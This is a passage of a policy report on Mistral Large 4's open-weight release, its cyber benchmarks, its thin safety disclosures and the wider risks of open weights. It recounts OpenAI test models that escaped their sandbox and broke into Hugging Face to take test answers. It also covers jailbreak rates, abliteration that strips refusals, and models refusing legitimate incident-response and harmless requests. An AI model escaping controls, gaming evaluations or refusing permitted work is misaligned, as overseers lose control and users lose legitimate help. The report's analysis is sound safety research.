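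Excluding the models that refuse the task gives a more useful comparison, and Large 4's lead then disappears. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives figures for the released version on what appears to be the same test, CyberGym-E2E, which uses memory errors in C and C++ programs. Large 4 scored 79%, level with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model from China. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76% and GLM-5.3 Flash 74%.

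The full GLM-5.3 scored 29%, far below its Flash version. Refusals may explain that too, or the model may have handled the test's setup badly.

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral's own release figures contradict the claim about cyber. On the wider Cyber Index, which covers finding flaws as well as reproducing and patching them, Large 4 scored 51%, behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. The more modest claim that Large 4 is very good at cybersecurity holds up. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that revised tests from Artificial Analysis exposed weaknesses in the model's programming ability but supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity.

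A model's willingness to comply is still useful to defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, its staff tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to respond. The models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Mistral can fairly argue that a safeguard has failed when it stops the victim of a break-in from investigating the attack. *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) reports a related argument from Lample, that a company can build its defences on an open-weight model without fearing that the developer will retire it.

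But attackers need the same skill, and the model cannot determine whether someone who reproduces a flaw will then repair it or exploit it. According to Mistral, Large 4 can distinguish defensive requests from malicious ones and refuses 96.6% of the malicious ones, the highest rate the company measured among open models, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

That figure is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three public collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. It mainly shows that Large 4 recognises requests that look malicious. An attacker who claims to be testing his own company's server is making the kind of request that Mistral wants the model to accept. Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If each rewording had a 3.4% chance of getting through, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed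 about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how little protection a high average can give against someone who keeps trying. The figure also does not apply to a copy of the model that its owner has trained not to refuse.

### What Mistral has published about safety

Mistral signed the Code of Practice, so it must write a safety framework if it has a model with systemic risk. Large 4 is probably one, because two months of training on 3,800 such processors would reach the AI Act's compute threshold even if they ran at about a fifth of their rated speed.

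Mistral does not appear to have published such a framework, although it promised one before the Code existed. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies committed to publishing, by the Paris summit in February 2025, how they would assess severe risks and when they would decline to release a model. At the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published such policies, and Mistral was not among them.

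Mistral may well have a framework that the public cannot see. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each systemic-risk model, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore know much more about Large 4 than customers and independent researchers, who are in practice no better off than if Mistral had written nothing.

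The public evidence on Large 4's risks is also thin. Mistral has released the model's cyber capability scores and its refusal rate for malicious cyber requests. It seems to have released nothing on the other risks on the Commission's list: whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, how well it can manipulate people, and whether it stays under its operator's control. Mistral also appears not to have published a test of what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, which is the most important test for an open-weight model. The company has promised a detailed technical report, but any results it contains on these subjects will come too late to inform the decision to release the model, as they should have.

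Outsiders tested the model before its release, but their findings about its dangers are not public. Stanciuc notes that Mistral describes the early testers only as governments and enterprises. The release announcement quotes one by name, the American consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. This is a customer's assessment that Mistral chose to publish. LeMagIT reports that the French security company Orange Cyberdefense also intends to test the model in depth now that the weights are public.

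The weights include Mistral's trained refusals but not the moderation Mistral runs around its own interface, so anyone hosting the model has to supply their own moderation. Mistral offers a classifier called Shieldstral, a smaller model that runs beside the main one and labels dangerous requests or answers so that other software can block them. It is available under Apache 2.0, according to rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*. Shieldstral could help a careful hospital or ministry, but there seems to be no published figure for how many attacks on Large 4 it would catch, and a malicious user will not install it.

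### What OpenAI disclosed about a smaller model

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a fairer comparison for Mistral than a closed model, whose developer can also report on its monitoring and account bans, because OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss too. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active, and is roughly a ninth of the size of Large 4. OpenAI released the model card with the weights in August 2025, fourteen months before Large 4 came out.

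OpenAI assumed that someone would try to make gpt-oss dangerous, so it tried to do so first. Its researchers trained one copy to answer harmful questions about biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking exercises. Neither copy reached the level that OpenAI classes as high risk under its own framework. The researchers also compared the biology results with those of existing open models and found that gpt-oss added little. Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response.

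The card also describes how OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and reports tests of jailbreaks and of the model's ability to speed up AI research.

None of this proves that gpt-oss was safe to release. OpenAI set its own threshold and ran its own tests, and a better-funded attacker might have got further. But critics can read the card and challenge OpenAI's assumptions, which nobody outside Mistral and its partners can do for Large 4.

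Cost is a weak justification for the difference. Mistral spent three weeks on reinforcement learning that made Large 4 better at coding and cyber defence. It could use the same methods to train a copy to misbehave, with far less computing power than it took to build the model. Testing for biological risks requires specialists whom Mistral may not employ, but it could hire them or ask a government institute for help.

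### Outside tests and Mistral's replies

The best-known outside test of Mistral's safeguards dates from May 2025, when Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells security tools for AI, published a report on Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two Mistral models that could read images. Of Enkrypt's adversarial prompts, some of which combined pictures with text, 68% produced harmful answers. Enkrypt calculated that the models were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text about the sexual exploitation of children, and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information.

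These ratios look more precise than they are. If a rival model fails once in a hundred attempts, one more failure halves the ratio. Enkrypt also chose the prompts and sells protection against the problem it found. A 68% failure rate is still bad by any comparison, and Mistral did not dispute it at the time. It replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, was working with the child-protection group Thorn and would study the findings in detail.

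A small study posted on an internet forum in 2026, before Large 4 came out, found that the refusals in recent Mistral models were still weak. No comparable independent test of Large 4's safeguards seems to have appeared in the weeks since its release, so the 96.6% figure is unconfirmed.

Mistral's broader reply to its critics is that customers should set their own rules. It argues that refusals by a provider can block legitimate security research, and that losing access to a model during an attack is dangerous. Both points are sound, and the events of June and July 2026 support them. They explain why Mistral publishes its weights and trains the model to accept defensive work, but not why it has published so little about the risks. It could release a framework and a full set of evaluations without making the model refuse more requests.

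## Open weights and the spread of dangerous capabilities

When Mistral published Large 4's weights, it gave up most of its power to stop people from misusing the model. The added danger depends on what people could already download, which in October 2026 included several Chinese models that were about as good at hacking.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see who is using the model or for what. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had detected and stopped since December 2025, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The report covers only the most notable cases, so readers cannot tell from it how much misuse Anthropic missed. But a developer whose model runs on other people's computers could not have compiled such a report, and it has no accounts to ban when a journalist or the police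 tell it about a crime.

A developer that publishes its weights also loses the ability to offer one model at different levels of risk. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. The difference, according to Lawfare, was that Fable's safeguards sent questions about cybersecurity, chemistry, biology or distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. This works only because every question passes through Anthropic's machines, so publishing the weights would in effect give everyone Mythos.

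Users of open-weight models can also decline later fixes. Anthropic could apply its new filter to every Fable user at once, but the October version of Large 4 will stay in circulation for as long as anyone wants it, even if someone discovers in 2027 that it has a capability nobody tested for.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

A model released with open weights keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them on purpose or damage them by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, cites research showing that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that retrains a model on its own patient letters could therefore make the model less safe without knowing it.

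Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lasts longer, because the model never learns it. Before training starts, the developer searches the text for material such as detailed work on making viruses more dangerous, and removes it. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit lab EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this on fairly small models. Filtering withstood far more retraining aimed at teaching the models about biological threats than earlier safeguards had, with little loss of general ability. But the models could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool. Filtering probably hinders a novice, who doesn't know which papers to look for, more than a trained biologist.

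Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is much less useful against hacking. Writing good software requires knowledge of how software fails, so a developer that removed this knowledge would ruin the product. Mistral sells Large 4 mainly on its coding and security skills.

Researchers are also trying to build models that resist tampering. In one method, the developer repeatedly tries to restore a dangerous ability during training and adjusts the weights until the attempts fail. Özcan and colleagues also discuss "unlearning", which tries to erase a dangerous ability after training, and encryption that would let only people with a key modify the model. They regard all three as early-stage. Other researchers have broken several tamper-resistance methods by changing small details of how they retrained the models. Encryption would also be awkward for a company like Mistral, whose customers chose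 an open model so they could adapt it without anyone's permission.

### Four to seven months behind

The best public evidence on how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

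The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, taking software apart to see how it works, or breaking weak encryption. AISI graded them by how much experience a person would normally need. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

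The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps and cross four sections of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attempted the attack ten times without human help, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on the 70 tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
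| Result on the simulated network | As far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a 100-million-token network run | $46 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: $85) | $1.19 |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched its closed counterparts at all four levels of difficulty. In the network test, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further.

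The prices may worry defenders as much as the lag. For the cost of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek about seventy times. Repeated attempts help a lot with tasks that the model occasionally completes, but they don't make up for a skill it lacks. This comparison uses the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. Refusals hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, mostly when it involved reverse-engineering software, and AISI asked again.

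AISI lists several limits to the study. Its simulated networks have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. AISI has fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

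In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its figures do not show whether open models will make similar jumps. If open models still lagged closed ones by the same amount of time, models as capable as Mythos Preview would have become downloadable between August and November.

Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because six months matters little when models improve slowly but a great deal after a jump like April's. The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

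### Biology is harder to measure

Nobody appears to have published an equally careful comparison of open and closed models for biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, mostly treats frontier models as a group. Its estimate of a four-to-eight-month gap between open and closed models comes from external data on general ability.

AISI found that the best models had overtaken scientists with PhDs at answering difficult biology questions, and that the models' advice on failed experiments was up to 90% better. It also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a range from 2.8 to 7.9. The probability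 of success rises by a smaller factor than the odds, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

Someone with feasible instructions for making a virus still has to buy the materials, follow the steps and notice when something goes wrong, and a model can't do the physical work. The models also struggled to design plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. Özcan and colleagues compare earlier reports by the US National Academies and RAND, and find that both organisations thought a biological attack would still require substantial expertise. RAND was more alarmed because it looked at general-purpose models and saw them as approaching expert level, while the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools.

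In hacking, by contrast, the model can carry out much of the attack itself, at machine speed and for a few dollars. But a software company can repair a flaw in days, and there is no comparably quick fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen. The case for caution about biology therefore rests more on the harm a single successful attack could do than on evidence that open models make one likely. Filtering training data also works best in biology, so it is reasonable to ask Mistral to do it. The company does not appear to have said whether it does.

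### What Large 4 adds

If Mistral had kept Large 4's weights private, a criminal who wanted a model for finding software flaws could still have used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which both beat Large 4 on the wider Cyber Index and would probably have been cheaper to run. According to Nolan, Artificial Analysis put the preview version's cost per task at over four times that of open models with similar ability. Mistral says that the finished model uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, which may have narrowed the difference. The release added almost nothing to the raw hacking ability already available. Nobody outside the company can make the same comparison for biology, because Mistral has published no results.

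Large 4 probably adds trust. A bank or ministry that would never install a Chinese model may well install a French one. Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care ask above all for "business continuity". Most of this wider use is beneficial, but some of it carries risk, because a popular model attracts more hosts, including careless ones, and more people who publish versions without refusals. Criminals would gain a little from that, though they already had good alternatives.

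One weakness of marginal risk as a test is that every developer can point to another's model, as Mistral can with DeepSeek's and the next developer can with Mistral's. Each release then adds little, while the capabilities available to everyone keep growing. A release also helps other developers, who can study the weights, build on them or distil the model's answers. A regulator that judges each release separately would miss these effects, so the AI Office should also consider how a release helps later developers.

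### China's draft export controls

Large 4 could also serve as a second source if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. That seemed more plausible after 16 October 2026, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed new controls on technology exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's export control list, with 14 banned from export and 26 restricted.

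China's proposed export controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or a paid connection, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Defenders also want models that can discover vulnerabilities.

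Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, gives some of the draft's numerical markers, including training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than two trillion parameters, and ability among the world's top ten. The compute figure is ten times the AI Act's threshold and about thirty times what DeepSeek's R1 used. But a top-ten test could cover the models that Europeans most want to download.

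For now, Beijing is lenient with open models. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and developers would get a licence to publish new weights almost automatically. Exporters have had to register some transfers since the day of the announcement, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October. But officials could later stop granting licences so readily. AsiaOne cites an earlier Reuters report that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models.

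If China restricted open-weight releases, copies already on European servers would keep working, but Europeans would lose access to new versions. A model that is no longer updated falls behind quickly when a new leader appears every few months. Large 4 is therefore valuable as a fallback, even for a customer who currently prefers GLM-5.3. The restrictions would also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, which most Europeans who worry about open weights would presumably welcome.

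### If Europe took the lead

A European developer whose open model was the best in the world could no longer argue that criminals had something just as good. A crude way to think about the added risk is

added risk ≈ extra harm per month × months until an equally capable model is available anyway

If Mistral published a model three months ahead of its Chinese rivals, it would be responsible for about three months of extra harm. If China had stopped releasing its best models, that period could be a year or more. The formula omits the help a release gives rivals, which shortens the lead but increases everyone's capabilities, and nobody can estimate the harm per month with any confidence. The formula still shows that two of Mistral's arguments conflict. Large 4 is most valuable as a second source if Chinese models disappear, but then Mistral could no longer claim that releasing its next model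 adds little risk.

A leading European developer should therefore do more before release than Mistral did with Large 4. It should test the model's capabilities with its refusals removed and publish enough of the results for outsiders to check its reasoning. It should also give defenders access to the model for longer before release. Mistral's three-week preview was defensible for a model that attackers could already match, but three weeks is short for one that can find flaws no other downloadable model can, since many companies take months to install patches.

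This would be uncomfortable for European governments. They would be asking their own champion to hold back just when it had finally taken a lead, and Chinese or American developers might use the delay to overtake it.

### When the defenders were locked out

Supporters of open weights most often cite the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that protect its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary program.

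The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and worked their way to a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they guessed that Hugging Face might store the test answers and broke in to get them, using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's later technical report attributes it mainly to an internal research model that the company had never planned to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part.

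While investigating an attack by an unknown party, Hugging Face staff first gave more than 17,000 recorded actions to Anthropic's Opus and Fable to sort through (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that this meant submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to running GLM-5.2, which AISI ranked that month as the best open-weight model for hacking, on its own machines. The team finished in hours what would normally take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the records had to leave the company.

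Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thinks the incident is the strongest case so far that unequal access to models harms security. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further, saying that American models should not face limits on tasks that Chinese models perform without refusing (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He has a point about those tasks, since a refusal achieves little when an attacker can download a model that complies. But that doesn't justify removing limits on tasks that only the best closed models can perform.

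Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It also said that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The advice is sound, and a European bank could follow it with Large 4. But Hugging Face only needed a model that could sort through records of the attack and wouldn't refuse the task, and one several months behind the frontier was good enough. The case therefore supports keeping today's open models available much more than it supports publishing the weights of a future Mythos.

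Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has AI engineers and powerful computers. A small hospital would need a host that could run such a model for it at short notice.

OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, who face fewer refusals. If it had done so in June, the team might not have needed an open model, although it would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, objects that people drawing up lists of a few hundred approved organisations can't know who will be attacked next. An emergency desk that could approve a victim within an hour would partly answer this objection, but nobody seems to have set one up.

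The attack is stronger evidence of the dangers of open weights than the defence is of their benefits. OpenAI's models were not trying to cause damage, but they ran with few refusals and no filters, and anyone can run an open-weight model the same way. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but someone who downloaded an equally capable model would leave such safeguards out.

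The case does not make closed developers look good either. OpenAI says that its own security team discovered the activity, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that the company did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had gone public on 16 July. OpenAI was fully able to monitor the models but apparently failed to notice in time. One breach cannot establish how often open models help defenders more than attackers, but this one was not an isolated accident, since similar break-ins occurred during Anthropic's own tests.

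### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed release with a series of steps. Government testing institutes and specialists in fields such as biology would first agree on what counts as a dangerous level of ability. A developer would then test its model against specific threats and make a documented argument that release was safe. Most models would pass, and anyone could then download them.

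A model that crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science would go only to researchers who had passed identity and security checks. The report compares this with UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to medical and genetic data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without getting the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for either arrangement.

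The report's best argument is that the present system is inconsistent. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, general benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test that could have shown this.

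Agreeing on the thresholds would be difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that its members have broadly converged on two warning signs for hacking: a model gives substantial help to people with little expertise, or it can carry out an entire attack by itself. But the details differ between companies. Meta's first threshold is an automated break-in at a large company with good defences, while Microsoft has four levels, from gathering public information to helping a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws. Several companies use words such as "significant" or "meaningful" without defining them. AISI's simulated network has no defenders, so tests on it could not show whether a model had reached Meta's threshold.

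Restricted downloads can also leak, because every approved researcher would hold a complete copy and one careless or dishonest person could make it permanently public. Medical databases carry the same risk, but a leaked model could help someone break into a power company. A sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models, although some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires direct access to the weights.

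The hardest objection for Europe is that tiers bind only the developers who accept them. If Mistral had restricted Large 4 while DeepSeek published an equal, Europe would have lost a trusted model, and criminals could have used DeepSeek's instead. The rule would make more sense if it let developers publish freely up to the level of the best existing open model and required them to justify going beyond it. Large 4's hacking ability would then not have blocked its release, provided that Mistral had also tested it for biology. This rule would let openly available capabilities grow whenever the least cautious developer released a stronger model, but a European rule can't prevent that anyway.

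Tiered access also brings back the dependence that open weights were supposed to end, because somebody has to decide who qualifies. If a European body made that decision, Washington could not cut off a French hospital, but a hospital in Morocco or Serbia would depend on Brussels much as Europeans depended on the White House in June.

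## Publicly funded models and public computing power

European governments and universities also pay for AI models that no company owns. Some of these projects publish nearly everything about how they trained their models, so outsiders can inspect them far more closely than Mistral's Large 4. But these models are much weaker. This makes them safer to release, but it is unclear how much studying them can teach us about dangerous models.

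### How Switzerland made Apertus

Apertus, the main example of a publicly funded model, comes from two public universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Apertus team publishes documentation for the AI Act.

Swiss public funding for Apertus came largely as computing time. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on the first version, acknowledges a grant from CSCS for time on its supercomputer, Alps. The report estimates that the main training run for the larger of the two models took about 6 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the run would cost $12 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs.

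Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the project (CSCS, 2026). Their team shares Alps with many other researchers. Because another project needed the whole machine for about two weeks, the team trained on nights and weekends, according to *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the current version (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

The team used only openly available data and removed pages from websites whose robots.txt files asked AI companies not to collect them. It checked these files in January 2025 for up to two million of the largest sites and applied the requests to pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a site's file was unavailable, the team kept the pages. It also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers and dropped the most toxic 5% of web documents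 in nine languages. These filters protect consent and privacy and reduce abusive language, but they do not target knowledge of pathogens or hacking.

A model normally learns from every token in its training text, but Apertus's developers had it skip about one in fifty to stop it from reciting copyrighted books. A rule chose which tokens to skip based on the preceding 50, so the model skipped the same ones each time a passage recurred and never learned the whole passage. To test this, the developers planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. On average, the finished model reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. It recited only 22 of 10,672 passages nearly word for word, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web contains many copies of these texts with different line breaks, so the rule skipped different tokens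 in different copies.

The team publishes the weights, code, training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), along with a charter of the principles it wants the model to follow. Engineers and researchers from the three institutions maintain the model, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, the team trained the first models further and added the ability to understand images and sound. The larger model's training compute is now roughly three-quarters of the AI Act's threshold.

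People who download the model must accept a usage policy and give an email address, which lets the team tell them about updates. The Swiss AI Initiative's download page for the smaller model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, advises them to download new weights every six months. The team handles requests to delete personal data by changing its filters and releasing new weights, so a host that skips an update may keep using a model trained on the deleted data. The licence also lets anyone pass on copies, including to people whose email addresses the team doesn't have.

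### Testing a copy that cannot refuse

The Apertus team assumes that somebody will strip out the model's refusals, so before release it removes them from a copy of the model. It uses a quick method called abliteration, which compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and removes it from the weights. The team and outside evaluators then test how useful the altered copy would be for harms such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking and child sexual abuse. A single risk that is both severe and likely can block the release.

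The Apertus test procedure goes further than anything Mistral appears to have published. It is less demanding than OpenAI's procedure for gpt-oss, because abliteration makes a model refuse less often but doesn't improve its capabilities. The Apertus team keeps its test criteria secret because they could help an attacker, and it shares its full review only on request. The public can therefore inspect the model's training data but must largely trust the team about the results that matter most for safety.

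The team does publish scores on standard tests:

| Test | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: harmful requests that succeed | 35.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| WMDP: correct answers to questions on hazardous knowledge | 51.4% | 53.5% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| ToxiGen: accuracy at recognising implicit toxicity | 70.4% | 81.8% | 62.5% | 86.8% |
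| PolyGloToxicityPrompts: toxic text in several languages | 4.7% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 7.0% |

The current 8B model complies with only 1.3% of harmful requests that users make directly, but with 31.5% of those that include a human-written jailbreak. With the first version, the team decided not to pursue jailbreak resistance and left it to whoever deploys the model. Xu and colleagues emphasise the improvements in version 1.5, but both models produce more toxic text than their predecessors.

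WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, on which guessing would score about 25%. The 70B model scored 56.7%, close to the 57.1% of Llama 3.3, a Meta model of the same size. Answering such questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work or breaking into a network. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". That is good enough for a model this weak, but the defence will become less effective as the model improves.

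Version 1.5 also seems too cautious. On a set of mostly harmless questions that sound dangerous, the 8B model refused 3.6% after the first stage of its chat training and 81.5% at the end. Because the team publishes a checkpoint from each stage, anyone can confirm that most of the increase came from preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The earlier checkpoints presumably also give criminals a version with weaker refusals, so they don't have to weaken the refusals themselves.

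### Public models inside the EU

Several EU projects have similar aims. A group of European universities and companies built EuroLLM. ALIA is the Spanish government's project at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and OpenEuroLLM brings together 20 organisations from across Europe. The Dutch research organisation TNO leads GPT-NL, which gets some of its training text from news publishers under contract. These publishers have agreed to the training, but the contracts also prevent outsiders from inspecting some of the data.

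The HarmBench scores in the table all come from tests that Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran in 2025, which did not include OpenEuroLLM or GPT-NL.

| Project | Public funding | Stage | Openness | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss computing time | Version 1.5 released July 2026; up to 70 billion parameters | Fully open | 31.9% (70B, version 1.0) |
| EuroLLM | EU research funds and computing time | Released; up to 22 billion parameters | Fully open, according to the Apertus team | 8.0% (22B preview) |
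| ALIA | Spanish government | Released from January 2025; up to 40 billion parameters | Open weights | 14.5% (Salamandra 7B, from the same centre) |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million in total, over half from the EU | Three-year project, begun in February 2025 | Promises full openness | Not tested |
| GPT-NL | €13.5 million from the Dutch government | Training began in 2025 | Part of the data is private | Not tested |

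EuroLLM and Salamandra resist harmful requests much better than Apertus. This is an advantage for a company that runs a public chatbot, but it offers little protection against deliberate misuse.

None of the released models is near the frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The 70B model still trails open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. It is still good enough for some public work, and the canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate sensitive documents. Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The publicly funded projects could not afford to compete, since OpenEuroLLM's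 budget is less than a ten-thousandth of Leicht's $500 billion estimate for building frontier models.

### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU is spending far more on computers than on models. EuroHPC JU, a joint body of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers, now has 19 AI factories in 16 countries, a €2.6 billion investment, along with 13 smaller "antennas". Some of the factories do not yet have their own machine. In spring 2026, EuroHPC JU was still seeking a supplier for the Dutch machine. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 processors, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

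The planned gigafactories would be several times larger. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven, of which four would have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each and three at least 100,000. The Commission puts the total investment at €30 billion, up to €10 billion of it from the EU and national governments. But the EU has committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Any further money from the EU depends on its next long-term budget.

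The timetable for the AI gigafactories has slipped repeatedly. The call for bids was due by the end of 2025, then in "February 2026 or later", but opened at the end of July 2026. Bids were first due on 12 November. In early November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for one of the two parts to 4 February 2027, because governments needed more time to approve their contributions. The deadline for the other part was 3 December. The Commission had hoped to choose winners by early 2027 and start construction that year. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for operation, which now looks optimistic.

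If the sites are built, they could train models that the AI Act treats as a systemic risk. An H100 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, roughly 40% of its rated speed. The daily output of 100,000 of them is therefore

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At that rate, a large gigafactory would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, compared with about twelve for JUPITER. Many customers will share each site, so a single run would take longer, but one customer with a third of a gigafactory could still pass the threshold in nine days.

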